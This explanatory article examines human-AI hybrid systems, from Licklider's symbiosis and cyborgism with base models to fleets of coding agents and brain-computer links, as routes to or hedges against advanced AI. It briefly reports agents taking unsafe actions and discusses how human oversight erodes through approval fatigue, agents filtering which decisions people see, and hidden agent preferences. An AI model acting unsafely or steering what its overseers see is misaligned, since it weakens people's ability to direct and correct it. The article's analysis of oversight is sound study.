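# Human-AI hybrid systems as a route to, or a hedge against, advanced artificial intelligence

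## What a human-AI hybrid is and why it is proposed as a route or a hedge

A human-AI hybrid is a system whose results depend on the thinking of both people and artificial intelligence (AI). The smallest example is one person working with a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Some AI safety researchers practise an especially close form of this called cyborgism. A company can also be a hybrid if its employees share the work with AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks with many steps on their own, running code and searching files as they go. Some writers hope for a more literal merging with machines through brain-computer links.

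Proponents want two things from hybrids. Some see a route to very high capability, which people and AI together might reach sooner than AI could alone. The most extreme form of such capability is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Others see a hedge because they worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Nobody has solved this problem for very capable systems. Until somebody does, people who remain part of the work may be able to notice trouble and change course. Both hopes become more pressing if AI speeds up its own development so much that years of change happen in months.

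### Where a hybrid begins and ends

A spreadsheet adds up a column of figures, but its user does all the thinking, so the two together are a person with a tool rather than a hybrid. Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, illustrate this distinction with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. The machinery helped the player, but the player chose every move. They would count the Turk as a hybrid if the machinery had contributed any intelligence of its own.

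The boundary with purely artificial systems is harder to place. Prakash and Mathewson call AI "self-sufficient" only if it has drawn on no human intelligence at any point, including during its development, and they could not find an example. A program that recognises cats in photographs learned from pictures that people collected, so on their account it is a hybrid, as is all other existing AI. They wanted a broad definition because it pushes engineers to think about the people involved at every stage. But if all AI is hybrid, nobody can ask whether hybrids are safer than the alternative. It is more useful to call a system purely artificial if it does its work with no human contribution after people have built it and given it its task. By this definition, the cat recogniser is not a hybrid.

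*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as "the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence", with three conditions. People and machines must work collectively, so that what each does depends on the other. They must get better results than either could alone, and they must keep improving by learning from each other.

Of these conditions, mutual dependence is worth keeping. Requiring better results would make it impossible to test whether hybrids do better, because any pairing that did worse would not count as a hybrid. The learning condition is too strict, as Prakash and Mathewson point out, because someone who uses Teachable Machine, a program for training a small classifier by example, teaches the software without learning anything new. Dellermann's group seems not to have followed this condition itself, since *The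 Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) includes Teachable Machine in its list of seven real applications of hybrid intelligence. The paper also adds a helpful requirement that the collaboration continue while the system is working, so people who only label data or tune settings while a model is being built do not make the finished product a hybrid.

Prakash and Mathewson arrange hybrids on a continuum by who does more of the thinking, from mostly human to mostly machine. The most tightly integrated systems are in the middle, where both sides contribute equally. LookOut, an assistant that read incoming e-mail and suggested calendar appointments, belongs on the human side because the user made the final decision. Bolt, which predicted which situations would come up next and collected crowd workers' answers in advance, sits near the middle but on the machine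 side because the software chose which questions people saw. Some systems move toward the machine side over time. Calendar.help, a meeting scheduler, began with human experts doing all the work, then passed some of it to crowd workers and automated a few tasks. Its designers expected the human share, meaning the fraction of the work, time or cost that people account for, to shrink as data accumulated.

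*Cognition spaces* (2026) describes hybrids along three dimensions, which capture more than a single line can. These are the complexity of the AI, the degree of control people have over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange between the two sides. This allows for a hybrid in which a very capable AI does nearly everything while people keep firm control of a few decisions, which is roughly what people who propose hybrids as a hedge hope for.

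Even a person firmly in control of an AI system may be a weak check on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, highlights whether people form their judgement independently of the system or through it. For example, a radiologist who reads a scan before looking at the software's marks can catch errors that a colleague will miss if he has looked only where the software pointed, even though both have the same job and sign the same form.

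*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, distinguishes two measures of a hybrid's success. Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly, a program 90, and the two together 80. This is augmentation without synergy, because the program improves the doctor's results but patients would get more correct diagnoses from the program alone.

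### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the technology needed to make it practical. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, recorded what he did during his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, converting other people's measurements into comparable form, and plotting graphs whose meaning was then obvious. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) used the record to propose that computers take over the routine work between decisions, while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

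Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements, neither of which he regarded as symbiosis. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after another writer, the machine only extends the human arm or eye. In the second, which had begun to appear in large automated systems, human operators extend the machine by doing whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate.

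Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", and that they should be the most creative years in human history. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

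Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more interested in how to start the partnership than in how it would end. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect sketching a building on a hillside at a screen while a computer, his "clerk", calculates distances, redraws the view and warns that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings. By the boundary drawn above, the computer is close to being a tool, because the architect has all the ideas. Engelbart's contribution was to treat the person, the equipment, the language, the working methods and the training as one system. He attributed the amplified intelligence to that whole system, because the person's native intelligence does not change. He showed how much depends on the equipment by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it.

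Engelbart's research strategy is an early form of the route. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones, starting with computer programming. AI companies now use much the same loop, with AI agents in place of the clerk.

### One case of each role

The clearest example of a hybrid as a route is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. He said he had proved it "working with Claude", the company's language model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step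 of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over it the next day and confirmed that the steps are valid.

Both the human and the AI did some of the thinking. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Journalists disagreed about whom to credit. Williams put the mathematician in his headline, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the AI. Neither headline alone fits Alpöge's account, which also does not settle whether Claude could have found the proof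 without him.

The best current example of the hedge is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which uses AI agents to develop better AI while people direct the work. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which puts the human share of total hours at about a quarter. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the people's. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* says that people still set the research priorities, evaluate the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also gives a reason for keeping people in these roles. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares increasingly autonomous AI to an "alien mind" that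 nobody can assume to share human values.

OpenAI has also partly adopted this as policy. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in June that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". They expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028 "in tandem with our own researchers". This is a retreat from the company's goal the previous autumn, which was a fully autonomous AI researcher by the same date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. But Altman and Pachocki also argue for hybrid research as a route to advanced AI. They expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they say their own staff need such systems to make enough progress on alignment.

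A hybrid can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. The Riemann collaboration succeeded as a route but would be a weak hedge, because people cannot follow what it produced. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians can accept this because Lean checks the steps, and people need only make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. No such checker exists for a plan to train the next AI model, so someone who approved that plan without being able to follow it would have no real control over it.

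In medicine, by contrast, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a study in OpenAI's *Making AI Work For Everyone* that compared doctors alone, an AI alone and a doctor with the AI. The doctor with the AI did worse than the AI alone, because the doctor could not tell when to trust its advice and when to override it. This hybrid therefore failed as a route. The doctor could still reject the AI's advice, which is the minimum a hedge requires, but a doctor who overrides the AI at the wrong times offers little protection against an AI with the wrong goals.

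### What decides the matter

AI in December 2026 is capable enough that the human part of a hybrid already looks optional in some fields. The Riemann proof is one example. Another is the "automated research intern" that OpenAI says it has built, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next target, set for March 2028, as a system that could choose its own research questions. That target is only fifteen months away and is hard to reconcile with the June promise of work in tandem.

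The case for hybrids as a route or a hedge depends first on whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that hybrids beat people alone by about half a standard deviation on average. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, hybrids did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. Results varied enormously between experiments, so some hybrids may well outperform both.

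Keeping people in the system also takes time and money. Licklider thought computers were too fast and too costly to wait for one person, so he wanted many users to share each machine. An agent that waits overnight for a signature raises the same problem. If people slow the work down or add to its cost, competition may push them out. Altman and Pachocki themselves call the incentives of commercial and national competition hard to escape, and a company that keeps people in the work for safety's sake is betting that its rivals will not profit from leaving them out.

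People may also remain in a hybrid system without influencing what it does. Someone who approves whatever an agent proposes is still part of the workflow, but the agent has chosen the direction. Whether people still choose the direction is the most important question for hybrids as a hedge, and it can't be answered by counting the hours people work.

Finally, hybrids may matter even if they don't last long. In *Cyborg periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) expect many fields to pass through a time when human-AI teams outperform both people and AI working alone. They argue that even a brief period like this could be pivotal, because what the teams do then, for instance in alignment research, may affect which purely artificial systems come next and how far anyone can trust them.

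## Hybrids joined by software and organisation

Alpöge and Claude developed one argument together, while the doctor in the study Brynjolfsson described only took advice from a program. Both are hybrids, but a finding about one may not apply to the other. Such hybrids differ in who sets the goal, who makes the final choice, how often information passes between the parts, and how many people and AIs take part.

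For a hybrid system to serve as a hedge against advanced AI, people must set its goal and make the final choice, and they must know enough to judge the options. If the system is meant as a route to advanced AI, the exchange of information between people and models is the hard part to get right, because each exchange lets one side correct the other but takes time. The number of AI agents per person matters in both cases, because one person can follow a single model's work line by line but can't do that for fifty agents.

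### AI advises and a person decides

When a hospital buys software for reading scans, the program usually takes a scan and returns a recommendation, often with a confidence score or a mark on the suspicious area. A radiologist weighs the recommendation against the scan and signs a report. The hospital sets the goal, finding tumours, beforehand. Information passes once per case, from the program to the radiologist, so the program typically doesn't learn from being overruled.

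Brynjolfsson's doctor could not tell good advice from bad. People can do this more easily when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A programmer can run a suggested bug fix to see whether the error has gone, but a radiologist who disagrees with the software can only look at the same scan again and perhaps wait weeks for a biopsy. Such differences may help explain why results vary so much between experiments.

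People can also stop checking an AI's advice when there is too much of it. Many coding agents propose a command and wait for the user's approval before running it. Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, an essay on what knowledge workers will do once AI outperforms them, imagines spending 2030 at such a terminal, "mindlessly pressing Enter for a few hours". The user would still formally make every final choice, but after several hundred harmless requests he would have little reason to read the next one.

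### Tasks split in advance

In these hybrids, someone decides before the work starts which parts go to people and which to the AI. They can divide a job by its steps, as in Licklider's plan to give computers the routine work between decisions, or assign whole cases by difficulty.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) includes an example of sorting work by difficulty. An engineering leader at the company took over a team with a long backlog. One group of agents read every item, checked whether anybody was already working on it, and scored the complexity of each unclaimed item. Another group wrote code changes for the items with low and medium scores, which left the most complex ones for people. At first the engineers reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that had needed a person. They then taught the agents to send such decisions to people directly,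 and over time the leader gave the agents harder changes.

Each side works alone on its part, so information passes only at the handovers and nobody waits in between. The structure therefore takes little effort to run, but it depends heavily on sorting the items correctly. An item that looks simple but hides a difficult trade-off goes to an agent, which may also miss the trade-off. In the backlog case, agents also assigned the scores, so a single blind spot could cause both a wrong score and a bad fix. The engineers guarded against this at first by reviewing every decision, but this protection weakened as they handed more over.

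The division of work between people and machines also goes out of date. Anthropic advises teams to retest tasks whenever the models change, because instructions that prevented mistakes by an earlier agent can hold back a more capable one. In practice, work tends to shift from people to machines, as it did with the meeting scheduler Calendar.help.

### Separate judgements pooled by a rule

A person and an AI can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a formula can then combine the two into a final answer. Suppose a surveyor's house valuations are typically off by £10,000 and a program's by £5,000, neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighting, one fifth for the surveyor's figure and four fifths for the program's, reduces the typical error to about £4,500. A plain average would be off by about £5,600, which is worse than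 using the program alone.

The gain depends on the two making different mistakes. If σ<sub>h</sub> is the typical size of the person's error, σ<sub>a</sub> the smaller typical error of the AI, and ρ the correlation between their errors, the person deserves a positive weight only if

ρ < σ<sub>a</sub> / σ<sub>h</sub>.

The limit for the surveyor is 0.5. If the program's error fell to £1,000, the limit would fall to 0.1, and the surveyor's weight would be only about one per cent even if their mistakes were unrelated. So as an AI improves, a person's mistakes must be less and less related to the AI's for the person to add anything to the average.

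Yes-or-no questions need a different kind of rule. A radiologist might catch 80 cancers in 100 and wrongly flag 5 healthy patients in 100, while a program catches 85 and wrongly flags 10, again with unrelated mistakes. If the clinic recalls every patient whom either of them flags, it catches 97 cancers in 100 but also recalls between 14 and 15 of every 100 healthy patients. If it recalls only those whom both flag, it catches 68 cancers in 100 and recalls 1 healthy patient in 200. Choosing between these rules means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer. Whoever writes the rule makes that decision for every future patient, and the radiologist can't change it for an individual patient.

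Pooling fails if the person and the AI have learned from the same flawed records, or if a new case is unlike those used to set the weights. It also works only for answers that a formula can combine. Nobody can average two research plans or take a vote between two half-finished proofs, so research needs a structure in which people and AI can work on the same line of thought.

### A person steers the AI's thinking as it unfolds

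In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus (2023) proposed the closest arrangement of this kind. They were responding to a plan for OpenAI to hand much of alignment research to automated assistants while people mostly provided oversight. They thought building such assistants would bring dangerous AI closer and waste what was most unusual about the language models of the time.

Their proposal relies on base models, which are language models that have had only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kees and janus call such a system a simulator. Given the opening of a quarrel between two chemists, it will write both sides and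 favour neither. It can portray a character who has goals, but the process doesn't push the text towards any particular ending. Kees and janus compare prompting a simulator to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball always follows the laws of physics, but its destination becomes harder to predict the further it rolls.

A base model therefore makes a poor research assistant. When a page starts with a question, a correct answer is only one of many plausible continuations, and the model has no particular tendency to produce it. Long outputs lose coherence, partly because the earlier text is evidence of what kind of text should follow, so one mistake makes more mistakes likely. The model has no information about its present situation, including the date, beyond what is in the prompt. Its output also varies greatly between attempts.

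Kees and janus argue that these faults are useful if a person supplies what is missing. A system with no aim of its own will continue any line of thought. It can approach a problem afresh each time, which people find hard, and it readily works from impossible premises. Wild variation is a problem for a commercial chatbot, whose worst answers end up in the news, but a researcher can generate twenty attempts and keep the best.

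They also opposed repairing the faults. An AI that pursues goals, stays coherent, understands its situation and performs reliably is an autonomous agent, and they expected powerful agents to take control of the future away from people by default. A "genie", which carries out an order and then waits for the next one, and an "oracle", which only answers questions, seem more modest, but they don't avoid the problem because both need nearly the same repairs as an agent. An agent's preferences are also hidden inside a neural network, where they can shape its work in ways that its users don't see.

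Kees and janus define a cyborg as a system in which human and artificial thought both go into the work, but only human preferences coordinate it. Most steps in anyone's thinking happen without reference to a goal, and preferences matter because they redirect the process at critical points. In a cyborg, the person must do this redirecting, and being the more powerful partner or having a veto at the end isn't enough. People may not manage this in practice, since a model also influences what its user comes to want.

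#### How Loom works

Janus built an interface called Loom for this way of working. The user writes an opening and asks for several continuations. Loom displays them as branches from the same point, and the user picks one and asks for continuations of that. The user can also start a new branch from any earlier point, change a few words and regenerate everything after them, or abandon a branch that has gone wrong. The finished piece is one path through the resulting tree of alternative texts.

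Choosing a branch also changes what the model writes next, because the chosen text becomes part of its input. A user who always keeps the more sceptical of two passages will soon get sceptical passages without asking for them. These choices give the user a lot of control with little typing. Picking one of eight continuations at ten successive points selects one path from about a billion, which conveys 30 bits of information, roughly as much as six random letters. That is enough to determine the direction of a long text, but not its details. Similarly, janus found that any feature of the text could be controlled, but only a few at a time.

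Janus generated from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations at each branching point, depending on how soon a good one appeared, and usually branched again within a paragraph. Janus typed very little, often half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest path was about 300 pages. Some of this work was directly about alignment. For example, janus had the model write dialogues in which simulated researchers criticised an idea, or invent the comments that a draft might attract on a web forum.

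*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide to the method, describes a typical approach in which users request five to ten continuations near the start of a tree, for variety, and fewer than three after a few levels. Users could also adjust the "temperature", which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Values from 0.5 to a little over 1 worked best, and most output above 1.5 was gibberish.

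According to the guide, the method also works less well for scientific papers than for stories. Readers may take an odd turn in a story as deliberate, but one false claim in a paper makes more bad science the most likely continuation. Technical alignment research is probably more like the paper in this respect. The user also has to know the subject well enough to recognise a fabrication, so the method extends expertise but can't replace it.

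The evidence that any of this speeds up research is thin. Janus wrote that GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind most of these experiments, had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment work, because it was too weak. Janus did benefit indirectly, by learning how such models behave over months of close use, and in 2020 described why they do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, about two years before this was widely known. But this is the experience of one unusually dedicated user, who also invented the tool. Kees and janus themselves describe much of the evidence as anecdotal.

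#### What trained agents did to the design

The design assumed that people would keep supplying what the models lacked. AI developers have since built most of it into the models. They began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They then trained agents to stay on an assigned task through many steps and look up information when they need it. Kees and janus had argued against doing this.

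The immediate loss for Loom users is variety, because feedback training tends to cause mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer however often the user asks. A tree of continuations is of little use when its branches are all alike. Gwern, who has written with language models since before ChatGPT, finds that GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to understand his style better than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, even though the newer model is far more intelligent.

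The change matters more for control. A trained agent has tendencies of its own, so the person is no longer the only source of direction. The defining condition of a cyborg therefore fails, even if the person still has the final word. An agent also doesn't need anyone to choose its next paragraph. *The Compleat Cybornaut* warned in 2023 that a person with a goalless model might be much less productive than an agent, because the person becomes the bottleneck. In 2026, anyone who uses Loom can use an agent instead.

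Parts of the practice survive. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests exploring with a base model and then developing the most promising branches with a trained one. It predicts that freely available base models will remain even if the leading companies release fewer. Gwern reports that mode collapse has eased since 2023, and he now gets respectable fiction from trained chatbots. He still uses branching and pruning, but the chatbots do much of the pruning. He has them brainstorm many possibilities, criticise the results line by line and revise repeatedly.

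Kees and janus anticipated this pressure. They pointed out that a designer can make a missile more accurate by refining its shape and the way its operators aim it, but at some point the easiest improvement is to let the missile steer itself. They also warned that people would be tempted to record how the human in a cyborg makes choices, and then automate those choices.

### A model of one person

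Gwern's *Guardian Angels* proposes that each user have a language model trained to act as that individual would. Ordinary assistants show every user the same polite personality, and he thinks that they serve their owners' interests and that companies will use them to replace the people they now help. A model with the user's values and tastes would be less likely to work against them. The user would spend their time deciding what was worth doing, much as a company's board does, and the model would oversee other agents on their behalf.

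To build one, a developer would start with a model trained on data as diverse as possible, then train it further on everything the user has written, such as e-mails, chat logs and notes. Each new message or correction would continue to adjust the model's internal settings for as long as it was in use. Mixing in a little older material, which would add perhaps 5 per cent to the training, would keep the model from losing its other skills. Gwern thinks that plain training stores a fact in one form, which a differently worded question may fail to retrieve. He would therefore have the model write commentary on the user's documents and questions about them, then train it on both.

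The model would also query the user, and one way to decide when is to train several slightly different copies of it and look for disagreement between their predictions. The user's answer becomes training data, so the same question shouldn't come up twice. Gwern expects many queries at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day, with the model acting alone more than 99 per cent of the time. He doesn't want the queries to stop entirely, because he would regard a model that never queried the user as badly calibrated or badly aimed.

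At that point the arrangement is barely a hybrid, because the user does very little of the work and most of his influence on the results comes through a stored imitation of him. Whether he still directs the work depends on how accurate the imitation is in situations he has never faced or written about, which are also the ones where his judgement would matter most. Having the model ask him when it is uncertain helps only if it can detect its own uncertainty. Gwern accepts that the method doesn't solve alignment in general and probably couldn't oversee millions of superintelligent systems. He argues that it only has to keep the copy's values from drifting far within one human lifetime.

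So far the idea is untested. Gwern has founded a startup to pursue it, and in the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own writing. His test is whether he can enter one sentence describing an essay and get back something he would publish unchanged. He now writes less than one good piece a month and wants between one and three a day. Three a day would leave him 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each. Few people have a gigabyte of their own writing, so success for him would not show that the method works for others, but he expects later versions to need much less text.

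### A few people directing many agents

In January 2025 some AI safety researchers were urging their colleagues to prepare for fleets of specialised agents rather than a single artificial scientist. They expected every researcher to become a kind of middle manager whom agents would ask for guidance. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were working much like this, at least in software.

In Anthropic's account of its own teams, people first debate a long-term goal and write it down. People and agents then agree on a roster of who does what. One agent may be responsible for the data analysis while another enforces the design standard, and each has its own login and tools. Agents learn about the project from what the team has written in places they can search, so they miss decisions that are only spoken. They do the work, often with a second agent checking the first, and refer decisions to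 people when needed. People respond, correct mistakes and give an agent more freedom on each type of task at which it has repeatedly succeeded. One group of engineers eventually assigned its agents 500 bugs to fix independently.

Some agents also propose work, and people choose which agents may do so. A team at Anthropic wanted to make it easier for new users to get started, and an agent suggested rewording the error messages they saw. The change measurably improved the success rate the following week. The account accompanies a product that Anthropic sells for this purpose, so it emphasises successes, but it is specific about how the work is done.

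OpenAI tried a stricter version in a five-month experiment described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). Lopopolo's team built and released an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the product that way for comparison. The product had about a million lines of code, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. A small team gave the agents instructions and feedback, largely through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that wait for approval. The agents reproduced bugs, fixed them and checked the fixes on their own.

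In a talk covered in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described how his team had since used the same method to build ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents, again with no code written by people. The team used several layers of tests, confined agents to isolated environments and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang also reported problems, including low-quality code, which he called "slop", and unsafe actions by agents. He advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

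People in such a structure influence the result mostly before the agents start. Kathy Kam, who directs engineering for AI agents at Amazon's cloud division, says in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that the important human work moves to planning and design. In an experiment described on Anthropic's engineering blog, a researcher ran a group of Claude agents without a coordinator. Each agent chose its own tasks, usually the next most obvious problem, and some claimed tasks so that others wouldn't duplicate them. The researcher decided what would count as progress and spent most of his effort designing the agents' environment, because an agent left running in a loop is useful only if it can tell whether it is making progress.

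After that, attention runs short. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours worked by agents in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and the share of sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein says this fits what safety researchers have known since the 1980s, that automation changes people's work and adds new tasks rather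 than simply reducing it. He also points out that the study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

To protect people's attention, Anthropic has some agents whose only job is to decide which messages people need to see and to batch them. Some teams limit how much their agents may do in a day so that people can keep up with the reviews. This reduces output but keeps the final human choice meaningful. Filtering avoids that loss, but an agent then controls which decisions reach people. Using a second agent as a checker has a similar weakness to pooling, since two agents built on the same model may well miss the same errors.

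Less is known about hybrids of this kind outside the AI industry. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI, though as Anthropic's customers they are probably keener on AI than most.

The table compares the five structures. The kind of personal model Gwern proposes would fall between the last two rows, because it would learn from one person's close guidance and then direct many agents in that person's place.

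| Structure | Who sets the goal | Who makes the final choice | How often information passes | How many take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and a person decides | The person or an employer | The person, case by case | Once per case, from the AI to the person | Usually one person and one AI |
| Tasks split in advance | Whoever divides the work | Each side for its own part, unless a person reviews it | At handovers | Any number of each |
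| Separate judgements pooled by a rule | Whoever writes the rule | The rule | Never between the parts; each sends one answer to the rule | At least one of each |
| A person steers the AI's thinking as it unfolds | The person, who may change it along the way | The person, at every branch | About once a paragraph in Loom | One person and one model |
| A few people direct many agents | People set the overall goal; agents choose many of the tasks | People for what reaches them; agents and automatic tests for the rest | Heavily at the start, then in batches | A few people and up to dozens of agents or more |

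## Brain-computer links and uploaded minds

People who direct fleets of agents run short of attention, and their agents spend much of the day waiting for them. Software-based hybrids arrange the work around such human limits, but some writers think the remedy is to try to remove them through a closer physical connection between people and computers. A brain-computer interface records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both, and can let a user operate a computer without hands or voice. A more distant proposal, uploading, also tries to remove human limits, by copying the information in a person's brain into a computer and running the mind there.

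### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in stages. They would begin with brain-computer interfaces, then use tiny robots inside the brain to enhance their intelligence, and finally upload themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) summarise this sequence in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. Merging with machines appeals as a hedge because AI's progress need not leave people behind if they can improve as fast as AI does.

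Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks the main obstacle is the narrow channel between brain and computer. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018 (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). He thinks fingers are too slow, and that a fast enough interface would let people live in symbiosis with AI. He called this the purpose of Neuralink from a "long-term existential standpoint".

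In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so people and AI had better become one team. Otherwise people might turn out to be a "biological bootloader", a start-up program for digital intelligence that has no further use once the main system is running. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario" and thought it had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were directing people's behaviour. It could involve electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Many people have already merged by this loose definition, but that is little evidence of whether anyone needs an implant. Altman also doesn't explain why connecting an AI to someone's brain would give it the same goals as that person.

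Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a more cautious answer to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin argued that only a very powerful world government could stop every small group with a few computer chips from building a superintelligence, so somebody will eventually build one. He argued that it may think a thousand times faster than people do, and that people who use tools with their hands could not compete with it. They would therefore need to cooperate with computers much more closely, starting with brain-computer interfaces. The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy wants to speed up work on such interfaces for much the same reason, a position he calls "bci/acc" in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show.

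Some supporters would rather avoid surgery. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, says that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but predicts that headsets and earphones that pick up brain signals will provide much of the augmentation. It also gives a better reason for a direct link than typing speed. People know a great deal they can't easily put into words, and a device that detected this knowledge could pass it to an AI.

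### Ten bits per second

Musk's claim is testable, because researchers can measure how much information people produce. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister start with a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the rate is

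2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The estimate for typing excludes how hard the typist strikes the keys, since this doesn't change the text. By the same method, a lecturer who speaks 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second. A study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, probably because it counted less of the language as predictable. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for very different activities.

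| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The usual figure for human output, about 10 bits per second, is an order-of-magnitude estimate. At that rate, someone typing for eight hours without a break would produce 36 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

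These numbers alone don't refute Musk, because the hands and mouth could be holding back a faster mind. But in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, a competitor studies the cube for about five and a half seconds, then solves it in about seven. Studying would take much less time than turning if slow hands were the main limit. People also memorise cards at a similar rate, with almost no movement. Zheng and Meister conclude that the feeling of having far more in mind than one can express is an illusion, which they call "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

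This goes a little further than the evidence. All these rates come from tasks that people performed with their ordinary bodies, so the speed of any hidden stream of plans or meanings is still unknown, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* that counting the unconscious control of the body would raise the estimate (Zimmer, 2024). But he accepted it for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for working with an AI.

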